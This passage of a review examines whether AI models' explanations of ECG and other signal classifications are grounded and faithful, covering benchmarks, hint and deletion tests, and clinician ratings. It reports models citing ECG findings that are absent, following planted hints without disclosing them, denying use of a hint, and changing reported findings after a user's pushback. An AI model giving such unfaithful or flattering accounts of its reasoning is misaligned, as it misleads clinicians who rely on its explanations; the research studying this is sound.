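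The models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their deduction scores but only 0.18 with their perception scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can classify ECGs well without describing them correctly. The higher correlation arises partly because the deduction score and the accuracy both depend on the correct label. When Gemini chose among the eight hospital diagnoses, for example, the closest passage had the correct label in 32% of cases, and Gemini's answer was correct in 33%. The lower correlation is more informative but imprecise, because it comes from only twenty combinations of model and task. It agrees with the results for ECG-R1, which had high initial accuracy but low completion.

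In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from a plotted ECG. It cited "deep QS complexes" (QRS complexes with no upward peak) and deep Q waves as evidence. Both are textbook signs of a heart attack, but neither was present in the recording. A judge given only the text would have seen a correct diagnosis with suitable evidence.

Xu and colleagues suspect that Claude chose the diagnosis first and then invented the signs. But the false statement doesn't prove this, because the model could also have misread the plot and based its diagnosis on that misreading. The rationale would then be faithful, though still not grounded.

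OpenTSLM made the opposite kind of mistake. It correctly described the inverted T waves in one ECG but didn't link them and the tall QRS complexes to a thickened left ventricle. A doctor could have reached the diagnosis from that description, whereas Claude's would have misled a doctor who trusted it.

### Results for newer models

Neither benchmark seems to have results for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models on ECGs, but they scored the answers without checking the stated reasons against the signal.

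In July 2026, Li and colleagues published CardioBench results for seven general models released between February and May. The models averaged 17.25 points out of 100 on ECG images, and the best scored 20.15, but they averaged 86.38 when combining written test reports into a summary. *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), presented at a European cardiology congress on 29 August, also reported low accuracy, in a study of 599 ECGs.

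In October 2026, *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven sets of ECG tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol answered 56% to 60% of the questions correctly on three multiple-choice sets and scored 32% on a fourth, which requires the exact combination of answers. ECG-R1 scored 38% to 47% on the first three and 29% on the fourth. When the models had to list all the conditions in PTB-XL recordings, GPT-5.6-sol had an F1 score of 37.4 and ECG-R1 had a score of 22.9. ECG-R1's strong result on yes-or-no questions about a single diagnosis therefore doesn't carry over to more open tasks, even on recordings from the same collection.

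Wang and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on questions about ECGs that they had deliberately altered. For example, they might lengthen a normal PR interval, then measure the new signal and keep it only if the interval had changed as intended and the features meant to stay the same had not. Over three rounds of training, the model's average accuracy on the four question sets rose from 34.6% to 56.0%. Pairs of original and altered ECGs could also be used to test written reasons, because a model that describes the PR interval as normal in both versions has misread it in one.

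## Tests of whether the written reasons influenced the label

A rationale can pass every check against the ECG and still have played no part in producing the label. To test whether it did, researchers change what the model receives or what it has written and see whether the label changes. They can't randomise the network's weights, as they could for heat maps, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. In the main ECG test so far, the recording affected the models' diagnoses much more than their answers about the evidence. Nobody seems to have edited a model's rationale about an ECG or EMG to see whether the label changes.

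### What each test can prove

Suppose researchers test a model on 100 ECGs, 50 with atrial fibrillation and 50 with a normal rhythm. The model receives each ECG with a short patient history, writes a rationale about the RR intervals and P waves, and then gives a label. It correctly labels 45 ECGs in each group. The table gives invented counts for two possible results of each test. Three of the tests use only the 45 ECGs that the model correctly labelled as atrial fibrillation.

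| Test | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold all 100 ECGs | 50 labels are correct | 88 labels are correct |
| Replace each ECG with one from the other group | 12 labels fit the original patient | 88 labels fit the original patient |
| Reverse the findings in the 45 rationales | 40 labels change | 3 labels change |
| Cut the 45 rationales off after one sentence | 30 labels change | 2 labels change |
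| Add to the 45 histories that the referring doctor suspects a normal rhythm | 20 labels change, and 18 of those rationales mention the doctor | 20 labels change, and 2 of those rationales mention the doctor |
| Look for rationales that argue against their own label | 4 of 100 do | None do |

If only 50 labels are correct without the ECGs, the model is doing no better than chance, so its original labels depended on the recordings. It may still have used electrical hum in them instead of the P waves. If 88 labels are correct, the histories contain enough information for the label. The model may still use an ECG when it has one, so swapping the ECGs is a harder test. If 88 labels still match the original patients when the swapped ECGs indicate the opposite label, the model is not using the ECGs, and no statement about P waves can explain its labels.

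Reversing the findings means changing "no P waves" to "a P wave before every QRS complex" and letting the model continue. If 40 labels change, the text influences the label, whether or not it describes the heart accurately. If 3 change, the model mostly bases its label on something else, perhaps the signal itself. Cutting the text short is harder to interpret, because if only 2 labels change, the missing sentences may not have influenced the label, or the one that remained may have contained enough evidence.

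In the planted-hint test, the 20 changed labels show that the doctor's opinion mattered, so the 18 rationales that don't mention it omitted something that affected the labels. If no labels had changed, nothing could be concluded from a rationale that didn't mention the doctor. When a rationale argues against its own label, the label didn't follow from the text. But the absence of such contradictions is only weak evidence that labels do follow from the text, because a rationale written to fit a finished label would also agree with it.

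### Taking the ECG away

Oh and colleagues ran the first two tests on three models from their benchmark. In one test they withheld the ECG, and in the other they replaced it with one from a patient with a different diagnosis. The table shows the results on PTB-XL. As before, completion and depth measure how well the models got through the questions about the evidence.

| Model | ECG supplied | Initial accuracy | Completion | Depth (0–4) |
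|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | The patient's own | 85.9% | 6.4% | 1.79 |
| | None | 50.1% | 0.4% | 1.51 |
| | Another patient's | 54.2% | 3.4% | 1.51 |
| GEM | The patient's own | 84.4% | 4.4% | 1.34 |
| | None | 55.4% | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| | Another patient's | 54.9% | 1.8% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The patient's own | 63.7% | 6.8% | 2.08 |
| | None | 55.1% | 2.5% | 1.88 |
| | Another patient's | 55.5% | 5.4% | 1.85 |

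Without the right ECG, initial accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, so ECG-R1 and GEM do use the recording to choose a diagnosis. A perfect reader would also score about 50% on the swapped ECGs, by correctly answering "no" to nearly every question about a disease that the new ECG doesn't show. Depth fell much less, and the models kept 72% to 91% of it across both collections of ECGs. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models take a general impression from the ECG, but that having the right ECG does little to help them locate or measure a finding.

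The depth score exaggerates this contrast because one of its four steps, choosing which criterion to check, requires only textbook knowledge. ECG-R1 passed that step about 85% of the time on the cases that physicians also answered. If the rate was similar overall, about 0.85 of its depth never depended on the ECG. The remainder fell from 0.94 to 0.66, and guessing at random whether each finding is present would contribute about 0.43 to this. So the ECG did help ECG-R1 with the evidence, but far less than it helped with the diagnosis. ECG-R1's answers about the evidence are therefore a poor guide to what it uses to recognise a disease.

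In emergency care, a model's predictions may hardly depend on the ECG. *ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested whether language models that accept images could predict which patients would go to intensive care. The models received a patient's record with that patient's ECG, another patient's ECG or no ECG. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients who did and didn't go) of 50%.

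| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Right ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| Trained on outcomes with a standard method (LoRA) | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Trained to prefer the right ECG | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

The untrained model was barely better than chance, so its insensitivity to the ECG means little. The LoRA version is more informative because it predicted equally well with or without an ECG, and did so accurately. Liang and colleagues didn't test rationales, but if this model justified a prediction by "ST elevation in V2", the statement could be true and still explain almost nothing about the prediction. The last version depends strongly on the right ECG, yet it predicts less accurately than the LoRA version using the record alone. Using the ECG more is therefore not an improvement in itself, and the record may be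 the better source for this prediction.

A model should at least notice when there is no ECG. *ECG-LLM* (2026) reports that its model declined to diagnose without a waveform and asked for one, and that it produced incoherent text when given random noise. The check was informal, and the paper gives no counts. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model, given a blank image, correctly wrote that it could see no tracing but still chose an answer. When the researchers questioned it, it described two incompatible tracings, then said that the image was empty and answered again.

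### A rationale for "laptop" and the label "desktop"

TimeMaster writes its reasoning before its label, so the reasoning could in principle determine the label. Zhang and colleagues published a case in which it did not, where the task was to tell desktop computers from laptops by their electricity use. The written reasoning was that consumption was low with one sharp spike, that desktops usually draw more power, and that the pattern was therefore "more consistent with laptop usage". TimeMaster then gave the label "Desktop", which was correct.

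Zhang and colleagues don't say how often the reasoning contradicts the label. They suggest the cause may be training that treats reasoning and classification separately. Their reward supports this explanation. The contradictory answer would receive the full 1.0 for correct tags and a correct label, but only 0.1 if the label had followed the reasoning. When the reasoning is wrong, training therefore favours a model whose label doesn't follow it.

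The mismatch shows that something other than the written conclusion decided this label. It may have been the plot itself, or chance, because language models often pick their words partly at random. A model that gave "Laptop" a probability of 70% after this reasoning would still write "Desktop" in about three cases out of ten.

### Hints and missing evidence in medical questions

Most research on whether reasoning is faithful uses text questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces two of the main methods to 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the answer changed.

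Later studies found similar problems in newer models. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues showed in 2025 that models also justify answers after the fact without a planted cue, and that how often they do so varies widely between commercial models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint but denied seeing it.

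The review *Critique of impure reason* points out that medical studies of this kind are still rare. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from medical licensing exams. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily. When the researchers instead put the correct answer to every example question in position B, the models' answers hardly changed, so their failure to mention position is not evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

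Written reasoning may influence the answer even when it omits a hint the model used. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that hints can change the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention them, and they argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In the invented example, the doctor's opinion might lead the model to write "P waves are visible", and that sentence might then lead to the label "normal". A cardiologist reading the text would not learn that the doctor's opinion had prompted the sentence. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models given more room to reason mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

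Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether answers depended on the cited evidence. They required each reasoning step to quote a phrase from the question, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They add that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong, but this compares rates from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. The figures reported for it imply that a removal made about 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 33% of the wrong ones, or roughly five answers lost for every three gained.

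Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 exam questions. They had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed one concept at a time from the question. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. When it didn't change, they counted the removed concept as cited but unused. For comparison, they also reworded each question without meaning to change its content.

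| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason did. Some of the 23.3% is therefore probably due to unstable answers. One worked example counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a reason that mattered, but the printed case doesn't contain that term, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

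Redundant evidence shifts the figure in the opposite direction. If a patient has irregular RR intervals and no P waves, a model may keep the label "atrial fibrillation" after losing either sign, although it used both. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can miss such combinations. Redundancy could also explain why removals changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%), since easy questions tend to contain several clues. A model that is unsure of its answer is also more likely to change it. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts.

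Neither medical study used ECG or EMG recordings, and neither tested the leading models of late 2026. The hint results are the stronger evidence because the effects were large and the cause is certain. They matter for ECGs because a request form often includes a suspected diagnosis, which could act as a hint.

### When the cited finding is not in the ECG

In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu and colleagues suspect that Claude chose its diagnosis before it invented the "deep QS complexes". They point out that Claude's text states the diagnosis before the reasons. A language model writes one word after another, so the written reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis that precedes them. But the model processes the whole plot before it writes anything, so Claude may have misread the plot before choosing the diagnosis and described the complexes afterwards.

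A false finding could appear in an explanation whether the model reasoned from it or chose the label first. The physicians who worked with Xu and colleagues also found false findings in cardiologists' notes, and those alone wouldn't show that the cardiologists had decided first. Labels that are often correct despite false findings are stronger evidence that the written reasons don't fully explain the label. If misreadings were random, they would lead to the correct one of eight equally likely diagnoses only an eighth of the time, so a model that did much better would have to be using information it hadn't mentioned. But misreadings are seldom random. A heart attack changes the tracing, and the model may have detected a real change and given it the wrong name.

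When a rationale cites a finding that isn't in the ECG, the model may have misread the recording, or the diagnosis may have prompted the claim. Researchers could distinguish these by asking about the finding in a new conversation that mentions no diagnosis. Suppose 40 rationales cite Q waves that aren't there. If the model still reports Q waves in 35 of those ECGs, it is misreading them. If it reports them in 5, the diagnosis probably prompted the claim. To learn whether a misreading led to the label, researchers would then have to correct the false statement before the model gives its label and see whether the label changes.

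*Conviction Without Evidence* gives an example that favours Xu and colleagues' account. A model shown a real ECG correctly diagnosed a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. It ruled out one in the back wall because leads V1 and V2 lacked tall R waves and ST depression. After a single message arguing for the back wall, it reported both signs in the same ECG, so the suggested diagnosis had changed the findings it reported. This is one conversation, but it agrees with Oh and colleagues' result that ECG-R1's answers about evidence depend only weakly on the ECG. Diagnoses probably shape the findings that these models report, though a false finding in a single rationale doesn't prove this.

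### True reasons found afterwards

Doctors also explain some judgments after making them. A cardiologist may recognise atrial fibrillation at a glance and only then write "irregular RR intervals, no P waves". Colleagues can still accept the note because they can check both signs, which together define the condition. If a model writes the same note and it is true, it supports the diagnosis equally well, however the model reached its label.

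The argument works only where visible signs are enough for the diagnosis. They aren't enough to diagnose a low ejection fraction, so a true sentence about the ECG does little to support that label. A true reason found after the label was chosen also doesn't help a developer notice that the model responds to electrical hum in the recording.

A cardiologist who looks for P waves to complete her note may find them and change her mind. A model that has already written its label usually can't change it, so the doctor has to check the explanation. That can work well, because an explanation for a wrong label will often include a false claim. But an explanation can also cite only true findings and omit the evidence against the label. For recording C, which has a single premature beat, a model could write "atrial fibrillation, because the RR intervals range from 480 to 1020 ms". The measurements are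 correct, and the doctor would discover the mistake only by looking for the P waves, which the explanation doesn't mention.

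## How clinicians rate explanations

Clinicians can judge things about an explanation that a program can't, such as whether it covers the findings that matter for a diagnosis and whether an altered ECG could have come from a living heart. They have mostly rated ECG explanations favourably, even those from a model that did worse than random guessing on part of a benchmark. A favourable rating shows that an explanation is plausible. It may also show that the explanation is grounded, depending on how closely the raters checked it against the recording, but no rating can show that an explanation is faithful.

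### Five cardiologists and 84 rationales

In *OpenTSLM*, five cardiologists from one hospital reviewed rationales from the team's most accurate ECG model. The test questions follow 42 templates about disease, measurements or electrical noise. The team randomly drew two examples from each template, 84 in all, and at least two cardiologists reviewed each example.

The review form had three questions, each with three possible answers. The team derived the questions from a statement by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association on the skills a doctor needs to read ECGs, and from RIME ("Reporter-Interpreter-Manager-Educator"), a framework for assessing medical trainees.

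| Question about the rationale | Possible answers | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Did it identify the ECG features needed to answer the question? | Yes; some but not all; none | 65.5% |
| Did it connect those features properly to the final answer? | Yes; some incorrect logic; completely incorrect logic | 62.5% |
| Did it make proper use of the patient's background, such as age and recording conditions? | Yes; some of it; none of it | 85.1% |

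Overall, the team reports a correct or partly correct interpretation in 92.9% of cases. All four percentages are consistent with 168 reviews, two per rationale. "Positive" seems to mean a plain "yes", so in about a third of the reviews the cardiologist found that the model missed or misidentified a relevant feature. The 92.9% is harder to interpret because the team doesn't explain how it combined the answers to the three questions. It also describes the other 7.1% as cases of missing context, which would concern only the third question.

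The high score for context is the least impressive, because the model received the context as text and only had to repeat it. Some of that text may also have been wrong. The paper prints four ECG examples, from patients aged 37 to 66, and all four prompts list the same problems: baseline drift, static noise, burst noise, electrode artefacts, extra beats and a pacemaker. Yet in one example, the correct answer to a question about extra beats is "none". A fault in preparing the data probably added the list to many prompts. If the fault also affected the examples that cardiologists reviewed, they may have credited the model for mentioning a pacemaker that the patient didn't have.

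Another printed example contains an error that a reviewer could catch from the text alone. The question was whether the P wave lasted longer than normal. Without giving a measurement, the model wrote that the duration "falls within the normal range" and then answered "none", which matches the answer key. A careful cardiologist would mark the logic completely incorrect but could still give full marks for context, since the text mentions the noise and the pacemaker.

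The team describes agreement between the cardiologists in words and charts, without a statistic such as kappa. Some reviewers were consistently more generous than others. They disagreed most often about reasoning, usually choosing neighbouring answers and seldom opposite ones. But opposite answers will be rare whenever few reviewers choose the lowest option. If 65% of answers were "yes", 28% were in the middle and 7% were the lowest, two cardiologists who answered at those rates without reading the rationale would give opposite answers in only about 9% of cases (2 × 0.65 × 0.07).

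### Why the same model nearly failed a benchmark completely

OpenTSLM satisfied cardiologists but did badly on the benchmark by Oh and colleagues, in which a model must answer questions about each finding behind a diagnosis. It completed the chain of evidence in 0.71% of the cases from PTB-XL and 0.39% of those from MIMIC-IV-ECG. Several differences between the two tests explain how both results are possible.

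One difference between clinician ratings and the benchmark is that clinicians can give partial credit. If a rationale for left bundle branch block names four findings and gets one wrong, a cardiologist can choose "some but not all", which counts as partly correct. On the benchmark, one wrong answer ends the chain and the whole case counts as a failure.

The tasks also differ, since OpenTSLM learned to answer a single question with one paragraph and a final answer, while the benchmark is a conversation of about eleven questions. Oh and colleagues found that the smallest models, including OpenTSLM, often gave irrelevant or repetitive replies. OpenTSLM's depth score on PTB-XL was 0.18 out of 4, below the 0.32 expected from random answers. A model earns a full point for choosing the right criterion to check, so OpenTSLM can have passed this textbook step for at most 18% of the findings. It seldom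 reached the questions about the signal, so its completion rate is weak evidence of how well it reads an ECG. Its training questions also used ECGs from PTB-XL, so unfamiliar recordings don't explain the result. Both tests used a version with 3 billion weights, but possibly not the same one, because the developers built two designs of that size.

The cardiologists' form had no question about whether the final answer was right. On the full test set, the reviewed model answered 46.25% of the questions correctly. If the 84 examples were typical, about 39 of the answers were correct, though this estimate is rough because the team sampled every template equally and the templates were not equally represented in the test set. Even if both reviewers gave full marks for reasoning to every rationale with a correct answer, about a quarter of the full marks must have gone to rationales with wrong answers.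 The reviewers may still have marked these correctly, because a rationale can lead logically to a wrong answer. The 62.5% rate of full marks is therefore not the share of sound diagnoses.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the cardiologists checked the text. They had to look at the tracing to judge whether the model identified the right features, but they gave only one answer for the whole rationale. A cardiologist could approve a text because its main finding was right, without measuring the intervals it also mentioned. The team doesn't say whether the cardiologists knew the correct answers.

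A better comparison is the checker in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, because it also tests free text. It confirmed more than half of OpenTSLM's individual findings, but in most texts it failed to confirm at least one. This is compatible with the cardiologists' ratings if most rationales mix true and false statements. However, the checker's developers conclude that time-series language models perceive signals well but lack medical knowledge, while the cardiologists rated feature recognition and reasoning about equally. The scoring may explain this difference, because the checker gives credit for reasoning only if the text resembles a description of the correct diagnosis.

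### Ratings of altered ECGs and heat maps

Li and colleagues asked seven clinicians working in cardiology to rate ECGs that UniCoMTE had altered by pasting in segments of other people's recordings. The clinicians saw each original ECG with the altered version in red beneath it, along with the network's label and the label "normal", which the alteration was meant to produce. They rated how much more apparent the alteration made the signs of the disease, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful).

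The average rating was 3.69 and the most common was 4. Right bundle branch block had the highest average, at 4.04, followed by fast sinus rhythm at 3.89. Slow sinus rhythm had the lowest, at 3.11, and its ratings fell into two clusters. Clinicians can disagree strongly even when the average is near the middle of the scale. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 average 3.14, although none of them is a 3.

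For four altered ECGs, more than half of the ratings were in the two lowest categories. These ECGs had flat lines, an unchanged slow heart rate or a newly created AV block. The program had counted them as successes because the network's label changed, so the clinicians caught faults that the computational test could not. Some clinicians wanted the program to replace more segments to make the difference clearer, although Li and colleagues had treated a small number of segments as a sign that an explanation is easy to understand.

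The questionnaire has weaknesses as evidence that the method works well. Li and colleagues argue that altered ECGs are clearer than the output of two attribution methods, but they didn't ask the clinicians to rate those methods or a simple alternative, such as an ordinary normal ECG shown next to the patient's. The paper gives the number of ECGs as 47 in one place and 60 in another. It reports seven clinicians but thanks nine for taking part, one of whom is a co-author.

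Heat maps have received similarly moderate approval. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riek and colleagues of heat maps for detecting heart attacks on ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. The heat maps' average usefulness rating was about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is 61% of the way up the scale, compared with 67% for UniCoMTE's 3.69. The studies asked different questions, so the small gap doesn't show that clinicians prefer altered ECGs to heat maps. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rating of explanations for needle EMG.

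### How often researchers consult clinicians

In *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024) searched four databases for heart studies that used explanation methods. They found 213 papers published up to August 2023 and sorted them by how each study's researchers had evaluated the explanations.

| Evaluation of the explanations | Papers | Share of the 213 |
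|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 43% |
| Comparison with earlier publications | 79 | 37% |
| A computed measure, such as a deletion test | 27 | 13% |
| Judgement by clinicians or other experts | 23 | 11% |

The counts add up to more than 213 papers, at 221, because some papers used more than one kind of evaluation. Salih and colleagues report that 11% of the papers used computed measures, but 27 out of 213 is 13%. The review covers health records and heart scans as well as ECGs, and only seven of the 23 papers with expert judgement used ECGs. The review also predates most of the research on written ECG rationales.

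About half of those 23 papers don't give the number of experts, and four relied on a single expert. The largest panel had 13 medical experts, with an average of 16 years' experience, who assessed predictions made from health records. Researchers who consult clinicians may not ask them about the explanations. Pantelidis and colleagues had clinicians check the diagnostic labels of all their PTB-XL test recordings and a tenth of their MIMIC-IV data, but their methods don't include a clinician review of the heat maps.

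The expert evaluations are suspiciously favourable. According to Salih and colleagues, the explanations fully matched the experts' expectations in eleven papers and partly matched them in the other twelve. One possible reason is that researchers are reluctant to publish explanations that experts reject. Another, suggested by Salih and colleagues, is that many factors contribute to a complex heart disease, so two quite different explanations can both contain something an expert recognises.

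Comparisons with earlier publications are even weaker, because researchers can pick the publications that agree with them. Only one of the 79 papers reported a contradiction. Its heat maps emphasised the QRS complex in patients with long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical recovery, and the review describes this as a new finding. If researchers treat every mismatch as a discovery, the comparison cannot show that a heat map is wrong.

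### What can raise or lower a rating

Good writing can raise a rating without making the explanation more accurate. In the master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) turned the output of attribution methods into text with fixed templates and with a language model. Users preferred the language model's explanations and rated them clearer and more helpful. The signals came from motion sensors, not patients, and the language model at first added false statements based on its general knowledge of such sensors, which stricter prompts were needed to prevent. Clear wording helps when the content is accurate, but Jin and colleagues warn that language models often produce "plausible but clinically incorrect analyses" of ECGs. A rater who doesn't check the recording could easily prefer such an analysis to a clumsy but accurate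 one.

Li and colleagues used only ECGs that the network had labelled correctly, and they showed the clinicians the label. Knowing the label could have influenced the ratings. A cardiologist who knows that a patient has atrial fibrillation expects the P waves to be missing and may accept a sentence saying so without checking the ECG. Ratings of correct cases also provide little evidence about explanations for wrong labels, which are the ones that could mislead a doctor.

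Researchers could test whether raters check rationales against the recording by secretly pairing some rationales with an ECG from another patient with the same diagnosis. The rationale for recording B, the invented example of atrial fibrillation, gives RR intervals from 520 to 1050 ms, so a rater who measured the intervals on another patient's ECG would usually see the mismatch. If 65% of the genuine pairs and 60% of the mismatched pairs got full marks, the raters would mostly be judging whether the text suited the diagnosis. Neither the OpenTSLM review nor the UniCoMTE questionnaire describes such a check.

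Experts can also mark the important parts of a signal themselves, and researchers can then compare these marks with the heat map. Salih and colleagues praise a study by Zhang and colleagues that did this with optical recordings of the pulse and three attribution methods. If the experts mark the signal before they see the map, the map can't influence them. But a map still scores well if it agrees with the doctors, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

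Small panels add uncertainty. With 84 rationales, each reviewed twice, chance could move a result such as 65.5% by about seven to ten percentage points in either direction, depending on how closely the two reviews agree. The result also depends on how many reviews each cardiologist does. If one answers "yes" 85% of the time and another 45%, moving 20 of the 168 reviews from one to the other would change the result by about five points.

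A larger panel would make the average rating more precise, but it would not resolve disagreements about the ECG. Experts who relabelled difficult recordings for the 2017 atrial fibrillation competition often disagreed about the rhythm. Li and colleagues attribute some of their low ratings to clinicians who used different diagnostic criteria or disagreed with the label in the data. A low rating may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the rater would have made a different diagnosis. Asking raters for their own diagnosis first would help to distinguish these cases.

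None of these improvements would let a rating measure faithfulness. The cardiologists in the *OpenTSLM* study could judge whether the text was medically sound, but they could not observe what had led the model to its answer. *OpenTSLM* nevertheless presents the high score for context as evidence that the model offers "a transparent window into the model's reasoning".

### Three layers of evidence

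Bhardwaj and colleagues replied to the Utrecht experiments by Arends and colleagues, which found that heat maps differ between attribution methods and between retrained networks. Bhardwaj's group accepts that result but notes that it comes from one hospital and one type of network, so other designs might produce more stable maps. Their main objection is that the experiments did not test what happens when a doctor uses a map.

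They argue that medical AI needs three layers of evidence: how accurate the model's predictions are, how faithful its explanations are, and how the explanations affect clinical decisions. Success in one layer doesn't guarantee success in the next. The Utrecht experiments belong to the second layer. Clinicians' ratings don't fully fit any layer, because an opinion that an explanation is helpful doesn't test the model or measure a change in decisions.

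The scheme suits heat maps better than written explanations, which also need evidence that their statements about the recording are true.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also argue that a slightly helpful explanation that might mislead is not harmless. A convincing heat map could make a doctor too confident in a wrong label, or fix her attention on it before she has considered alternatives. The modest usefulness ratings they cite can't show whether this happens, so they propose randomised studies in which some clinicians see only the AI's prediction and others also see an explanation. Researchers would then compare how accurate the diagnoses are, how well the clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong.

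## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose comparing clinicians who see only an AI's label with clinicians who also see an explanation, but no published ECG study seems to have done this. Researchers have instead studied how wrong ECG labels mislead doctors, run trials of AI assistance in general, and tested explanations on X-rays and other scans. In the scan experiments, explanations sometimes made clinicians more accurate but gave little protection when the model was wrong.

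### What a fair comparison needs

To measure what an explanation adds, a study should have clinicians read comparable cases without AI, with the AI's label alone, and with the label and an explanation. If it compares only the first and last conditions, the explanation's effect can't be separated from the label's. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* uses all three conditions. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye, and the explanation was boxes drawn around the regions that most influenced the AI. Three of the six had also co-written the paper, so they knew what it was meant to show.

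Some of the labels also have to be wrong, because if they are always right, anything that persuades clinicians to follow them will raise clinicians' accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and lists this as a limitation.

Here are invented results for clinicians who read 100 ECGs in each condition. The AI's label is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20.

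| What the clinicians see | Correct when the label is right (of 80) | Correct when the label is wrong (of 20) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| ECG and label | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| ECG, label and explanation | 74 | 6 | 80 |

The explanation raises clinicians' overall accuracy from 78% to 80%, but with it they correctly diagnose 6 of the 20 wrongly labelled ECGs, compared with 14 when they work alone. A paper that gave only the average would report a success, even though patients would be worse off if the extra errors were missed heart attacks and the extra correct diagnoses were of harmless premature beats.

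The average also depends on how good the model is. The change that the explanation brings is

change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of labels that are right, g is the gain in accuracy on those cases and l is the loss on the others. In the example, g is 7.5 percentage points (6 of 80) and l is 20 (4 of 20), so the change is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 2 points. With the same g and l, the explanation would do harm on average if the model were right less than about 73% of the time. At the 39% error rate that *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports for automatic readings, the explanation would lower accuracy by about three points.

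Researchers can also test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested this by secretly shuffling the reasons for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases, so that the wrong factors seemed to matter. If clinicians find shuffled reasons as persuasive as real ones, they aren't checking the reasons.

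### Wrong labels on ECGs

Nearly all modern ECG machines suggest a diagnosis, usually without giving a reason. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested how such suggestions affect 30 junior doctors, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. One round had no suggestions, one had a single suggestion per ECG (deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs), and the last had four per ECG, exactly one of which was correct.

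When the single suggestion was right, the cardiology trainees and the other doctors both accepted it nearly 90% of the time and were about equally accurate. When it was wrong, the cardiology trainees accepted it in 30.7% of cases and the others in 42.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same 9,000 readings and reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 43% in the cardiology group and 59% in the other. The doctors' confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right.

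The doctors had no patient histories, which might have helped them spot wrong suggestions. But half of the suggestions were wrong, and a doctor who noticed this would have become more suspicious than one whose software is usually right.

Experience seems to give clinicians only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

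In everyday ECG reading, the pattern across experience levels is less regular. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed the automated reading of about 30% of 159,630 ECGs. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These rates alone can't show who relied too much on the software, because accepting a correct reading is the right decision.

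### Trials on ECG, EMG and sleep recordings

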